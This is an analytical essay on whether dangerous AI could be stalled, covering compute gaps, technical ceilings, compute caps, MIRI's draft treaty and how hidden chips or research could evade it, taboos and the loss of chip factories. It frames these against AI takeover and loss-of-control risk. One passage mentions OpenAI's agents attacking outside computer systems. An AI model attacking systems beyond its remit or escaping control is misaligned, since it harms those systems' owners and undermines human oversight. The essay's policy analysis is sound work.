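Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI suggested a much larger gap in a 2025 podcast. They expected training runs to use 1,000 times more compute by 2030. Sevilla guessed that AI would need perhaps another 100-fold increase to do all cognitive work, which he expected around 2034. Together, these increases multiply raw compute by 100,000. If algorithms also kept improving at nearly their recent pace over those nine years, effective compute would grow more than a billionfold. Sevilla called his method very crude, and Edelman's 90% interval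 for when AI could do all cognitive work ran from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

Some of what they expected from that extra compute has already happened. Sevilla's most likely story was that by 2030, AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics. Edelman said she would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. AI proved it in November 2026. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it could have grown only about tenfold since the podcast. This is good evidence that the gap in mathematics was smaller than they thought. It is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly, such as running a company or planning an attack over many months.

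Comparisons with the brain leave an even wider range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a well-known forecast that Ajeya Cotra built from five such guesses. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the calculations done by brains over the course of evolution. The largest training run on a public list from Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Closing a gap of that size would take longer than any stall considered here, but developers don't have to repeat evolution. The estimate cited earlier for one brain's computation over thirty years of learning is less than the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, though higher estimates of the brain's speed would make it more.

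Forecasts based on these comparisons were too slow mainly because effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as forecasters had assumed. That error is weak evidence about how much compute dangerous AI needs, so the size of the gap remains a guess.

On balance, the abilities of AI in late 2026 make a gap of 100 million hard to defend if scaling up present methods is enough. Someone who thinks an important method is missing can answer that effective compute is the wrong measure. Davidson's framework assumes that developers reach full automation without a new kind of algorithm. If they need one, the delay depends on how soon somebody finds it, and finding two or three in succession could take decades even if chips were plentiful.

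### Whether AI could have a ceiling

A permanent technical stall would require some barrier that more compute and research could not remove. Cappelen and colleagues count a stall as a "technical plateau" only if it keeps AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity by either of the main routes, loss of control or misuse by terrorists. A limit that stopped AI from taking over but still let it design a deadly virus would not count.

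One argument for a ceiling is that learning, reasoning, creativity and other abilities may not add up to a single quantity, a possibility the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed. If they don't, the ideas of a machine "more intelligent than any human" and of a series of ever more intelligent machines may have no clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues cite a reply from Bostrom, who imagines a being with human thoughts that runs a trillion times faster. Such a being would be enormously powerful whether or not intelligence is one quantity.

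There are three arguments against expecting a plateau. AI could improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. Millions of AIs with ordinary human ability could be dangerous even without superintelligence. And scaling laws suggest that language models will keep improving as developers add compute.

The argument from scaling laws fails in a stall because it assumes that compute keeps growing. A shortage of chips might also limit self-improvement. The argument from numbers is less affected, because the world already has so much hardware. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If an AI as capable as a person could run on one H100, these chips could support 20 million copies. If each copy needed a thousand H100s, they could support only 20,000, which is still more experts than most weapons programmes have ever employed.

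El Louadi made the sceptics' case in late 2025, writing that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, no system had shown sustained self-improvement without human help. Experiments had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people had devised every major new design. El Louadi also doubts that training can lead to the open-ended redesign Good imagined, because it adjusts a model towards a goal that people chose, using data that people chose.

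METR found in November 2026 that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so El Louadi's claim that AI does not speed up its own development is out of date. His claim about full autonomy still holds. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

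His objection in principle is weaker, because a narrow training goal can produce a system with broad abilities. Evolution also selected for one fixed thing, reproduction, and it produced people who design computers.

The human brain is also the strongest evidence against any claim that physics or mathematics rules out human-level AI. Even if brains rely on a process that digital chips can't imitate, engineers could still try to build a different kind of machine that uses the same process.

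The reply shows only that human-level ability is possible, so a ceiling slightly above the best humans is still conceivable. Such a ceiling would offer little protection, because developers can copy an AI and run it faster than a person thinks. To keep everyone safe, the ceiling would have to hold AI below human level in some ability that every catastrophe requires, and it would have to apply to every method, including ones that imitate the brain. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't plan as well as a competent manager would be consistent with a ceiling on present methods, but it wouldn't show that later methods must have the same weakness.

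A more plausible barrier is that people never work out how to build such a system. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this, since their plateau scenario requires only that the science be too difficult. The brain proves that a solution exists, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach it. Unlike evolution, researchers can study a working example and deliberately test many designs. This makes permanent failure unlikely, but the search could still take a century.

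Even the possibility of a technical plateau lowers the estimated risk from AI. Cappelen and colleagues treat a plateau as the first of four layers of protection, followed by a ban, AI with harmless goals, and the ability to detect and disable AI with harmful ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%, compared with 12.5% without the technical plateau. If a plateau has only a 10% chance of happening, it lowers the risk by a tenth. Someone who is 80% sure that technical limits or a ban will keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful still needs at least 75% confidence that one of the remaining protections will work to keep the risk below 5%.

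## Bans, public refusal and loss of chip supply as lasting stalls

Even if dangerous AI were technically possible and affordable, governments could stop it by banning it everywhere, permanently. Premise 5 is that they will fail to do this. Most plans for a ban start with a limit on the compute a developer may use to train a model, since inspectors can count chips but can't predict what a model will be able to do.

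### Why a cap on compute leaks

As algorithms improve, models that used to exceed a training cap fit under it. To keep them out of reach, regulators have to lower the cap at the same rate:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes g to be about 3, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested 60 for developers catching up with an existing capability.

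The table applies both figures, and the 24% a year that Patel and Han found for better training recipes alone, to a starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows when developers could train a model as good as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, if the cap stayed at 10²⁴. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after five years | Time until a fixed cap allows today's largest run |
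|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | 8 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | 29 years |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 years |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 months |

According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. If training efficiency tripled each year, regulators would have to police runs costing about $4,000 after five years. If it rose 60-fold each year, they would by then have to forbid runs equal to about one second of work by a single H100. Gains that fast can't last five years, but eighteen months of them would be enough to make a fixed cap ineffective.

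Even a cap held at 10²⁴ FLOP would slow research but not stop it, because half of the innovations Barnett catalogued would have been possible under a much lower cap.

Some progress during a stall would come without warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. A developer can also train a smaller model and run it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or tries many answers. The laws it surveys set compute thresholds for training but not for running a model.

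*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise the compute threshold quickly, but they would first have to agree on one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name an absolute limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference that algorithms improving threefold a year would make up in a little over six years.

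### An agreement that also restricts research

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI tried to close these leaks with a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the main limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build it with the methods available when the agreement starts.

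Owners of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have 120 days to move it to a declared facility open to inspectors. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could stay outside these facilities, but it would need two years to reach the cap. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because so few companies make them.

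None of this stops algorithms from improving, so members would also restrict research. They would control or ban work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. Barnett also thinks governments would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

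This agreement would deliberately hold back both algorithms and chips, which a financial crash might slow only by accident, so it undermines premises 2 and 3 as well as premise 5. But Scher and colleagues still intend the halt as a postponement. They want it to last, potentially for decades, until alignment researchers have a record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

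### Hidden chips and hidden research

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find a data centre with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the cap in 12 days but would need 16 years to match the largest known training run, while 10,000 would need about 19 months. A cluster small enough to escape notice would therefore be much too slow to train a comparable model, unless secret research had reduced the compute required.

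The inspection rules would let the United States or China veto a search of its own territory. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the coalition's executive council agrees unanimously, and those two countries are the council's first members. Each would have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

Research is harder to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI unnoticed. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need little compute, tracking chips wouldn't reveal their work.

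The draft also depends on how capable AI is when the agreement starts. It assumes that the models available in August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so members could let people run them freely. METR's findings at Anthropic in November 2026 make that assumption doubtful. Barnett warns that rules for human researchers would achieve far less once AI can do the research. He also thinks creating such a model would be almost impossible to reverse. The weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, a few chips can run it, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Countries that signed the agreement now would probably have to monitor what people do with existing models, which the draft was designed to avoid.

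### Defection, power and the end of an agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members could therefore act against outsiders too, first with sanctions, then with sabotage or the seizure of chips, and as a last resort with military strikes on data centres. A small country would have to take that threat seriously, but it is much weaker against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and are the two countries best able to build superintelligence.

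*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a worldwide ban would need something like a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The reply is reasonable for a halt of ten or twenty years but weaker for a permanent one, because a government strong enough to enforce a ban for centuries would also be very hard to remove.

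The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters, but a country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to do so. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles also had no end date, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Signatories to the AI Futures Project's plan would need to keep to it for only about a decade.

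If the agreement collapsed, developers would resume with roughly the methods they had when it began, but perhaps with far more chips, because factories could keep making them for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit yearly chip production to prevent such an overhang.

### When societies refuse

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "cultural plateau" for a future in which humanity bans research towards extremely powerful AI and keeps the ban for thousands of years, through treaties, taboos or controls on chips. The mildest version would allow current systems and forbid more general ones, but the line between them is blurred. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages clearer still. But these stricter bans would take away more of what people value, so more people would want them lifted and they would be harder to keep.

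Any such ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and find a way to act together. Acting together is difficult because each developer keeps the rewards of its own progress while everyone shares the risk.

More people now believe in the danger. Cappelen and colleagues quote an older interview in which Amodei said there was no emergency yet. By November 2026 he was proposing legal limits on how soon companies may use their new models for research. But people may be finding it harder to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, because they give up more by stopping once their work and public services depend on AI.

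Public debate might produce a ban, as it helped to end slavery. Rulers might also ban AI to protect their own position, or AI systems might persuade people to stop. The remaining route is an accident, which would have to be large, clearly the fault of AI and hard to prevent with a small technical fix. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, AI was clearly at fault, but nobody was hurt and a developer could hope to fix the cause. An accident big enough to convince everyone is less likely than a smaller one, and it might be the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent.

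### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people hold back from valuable technologies more often than they notice. Her examples include human cloning, genetic engineering of people, nuclear power and geoengineering. AI Impacts has since collected such cases under the name "resisted technological temptations".

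Grace also doubts that countries are trapped in a race. She argues that if AI would probably kill whoever builds it, no country gains by building it first, and each has its own reason to stop. But this argument persuades only people who think the danger is that great, and a government that puts the risk at 5% may still want to build it first.

Three cases show what restraint has depended on.

| Technology | Profit | Visibility | Cost | Who could do it | Record of restraint |
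|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Laboratory work is easy to hide, a cloned child less so | Low | Many laboratories | No confirmed case in 30 years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, often with subsidies | Very high | Billions of dollars | Dozens of countries | Decades in some countries, never worldwide |
| Biological weapons | None, and doubtful military value | Low | Modest | Many governments | Treaty since 1975, with one huge breach |
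| Frontier AI | Very large | High for data centres, low for research | Billions of dollars, but falling | A handful of developers, with more following | None so far |

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, but there is also little to gain, most attempts on animals fail, and a cloned child would take years to grow up. One determined person can break a taboo like this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and he went to prison for it. The girls' birth did not make it much easier for anyone else to edit a baby's genes, whereas a single dangerous AI could do irreversible harm.

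Nuclear power is a closer comparison in the amount of money at stake. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last one in 2023. Cappelen and colleagues attribute this to accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, though American utilities had already begun cancelling orders because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Meanwhile, China built dozens of reactors. A country that refuses nuclear power avoids reactor accidents on its own soil, but a country that refuses to build AI could still be harmed by one built elsewhere.

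The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest the world has come to banning something cheap and easy to hide. It took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. Most other countries seem to have complied, partly because such weapons are hard to aim and nobody makes money from them. Armies and companies would lose far more by giving up advanced AI.

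AI differs from all three cases mainly in how profitable it is. A ban on it would be easiest to verify while training still takes huge data centres and only a few developers can afford them. Both conditions weaken as methods improve, so a ban that began with a compute cap would gradually resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, in that many people could break it in secret.

### Losing the chip factories

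War or disaster could cut off the supply of chips even without an agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory.

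Destroying the plants would leave the chips already in data centres working. The world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. If chips last five years and nobody can replace them, about 90% of today's computing power would still be working after three years and 70% after four. The loss would therefore resemble a freeze in compute at first, and nearly all the remaining capacity would fail during the fifth year.

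Rebuilding might take about that long. Epoch AI estimates the lead time for an advanced chip factory at four to five years, and TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, but the survivors would be repeating a known process. Recovery would take longer if a war also killed or scattered the engineers, or stopped ASML's production. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.

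Researchers would keep working in the meantime. According to the research equation, algorithms would become 7 to 34 times as efficient over four and a half years of frozen compute, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A war over Taiwan might reduce that gain, since armies would want the remaining chips. It would also give governments a strong reason to pay for new factories.

A much wider collapse, after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could stop AI for far longer. Chips would fail within years, and survivors would have to restore power grids, mines and precision engineering before they could make more. Modern deep learning began 65 years after the first transistor, in a world that already had all of those. Books and surviving machines would shorten a second attempt, but the loss of people and easily mined fuel could lengthen it. The survivors might also reach dangerous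 AI with weaker institutions than today's. Since this kind of stall would itself result from a global catastrophe, it would not reassure anyone worried about catastrophe in general.

### How long each would hold

Nobody has measured how long such stalls last. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, with the longest first.

| Stall | How long it might hold | What would end it |
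|---|---|---|
| Collapse of industrial civilisation | Many decades to centuries | Recovery |
| Worldwide refusal with a strong taboo | Several decades, perhaps longer | Fading memory, or methods cheap enough for one small group |
| Agreement on training, chips and research | 10 to 30 years | Withdrawal, secret research or a decision to resume |
| Loss of the leading chip factories | 5 to 10 years | New factories |
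| Cap on training compute alone | 2 to 6 years, longer if algorithms improve slowly | Better algorithms |

A public taboo on AI scaling could make a stall last longer than an agreement would, because the taboo could outlast the governments that signed the agreement. But no taboo has yet held against profits as large as those from AI. The two would work better together, since a taboo would deter most of the people the agreement's inspectors can't watch, and the inspectors could look for the few who reject it.

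The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a rough idea of how often an agreement might fail. It has lasted since 1970 and almost every country belongs to it, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then. Scher and colleagues point out that with superintelligence even one such failure would be too many. Three failures in 56 years is about 5% a year. At that rate, an agreement on AI would have about a one in three chance of lasting twenty years without a failure, and a 7% chance of lasting fifty. The power to strike at outsiders might lower the rate. Cheaper training would raise it for as long as anyone kept improving training methods.
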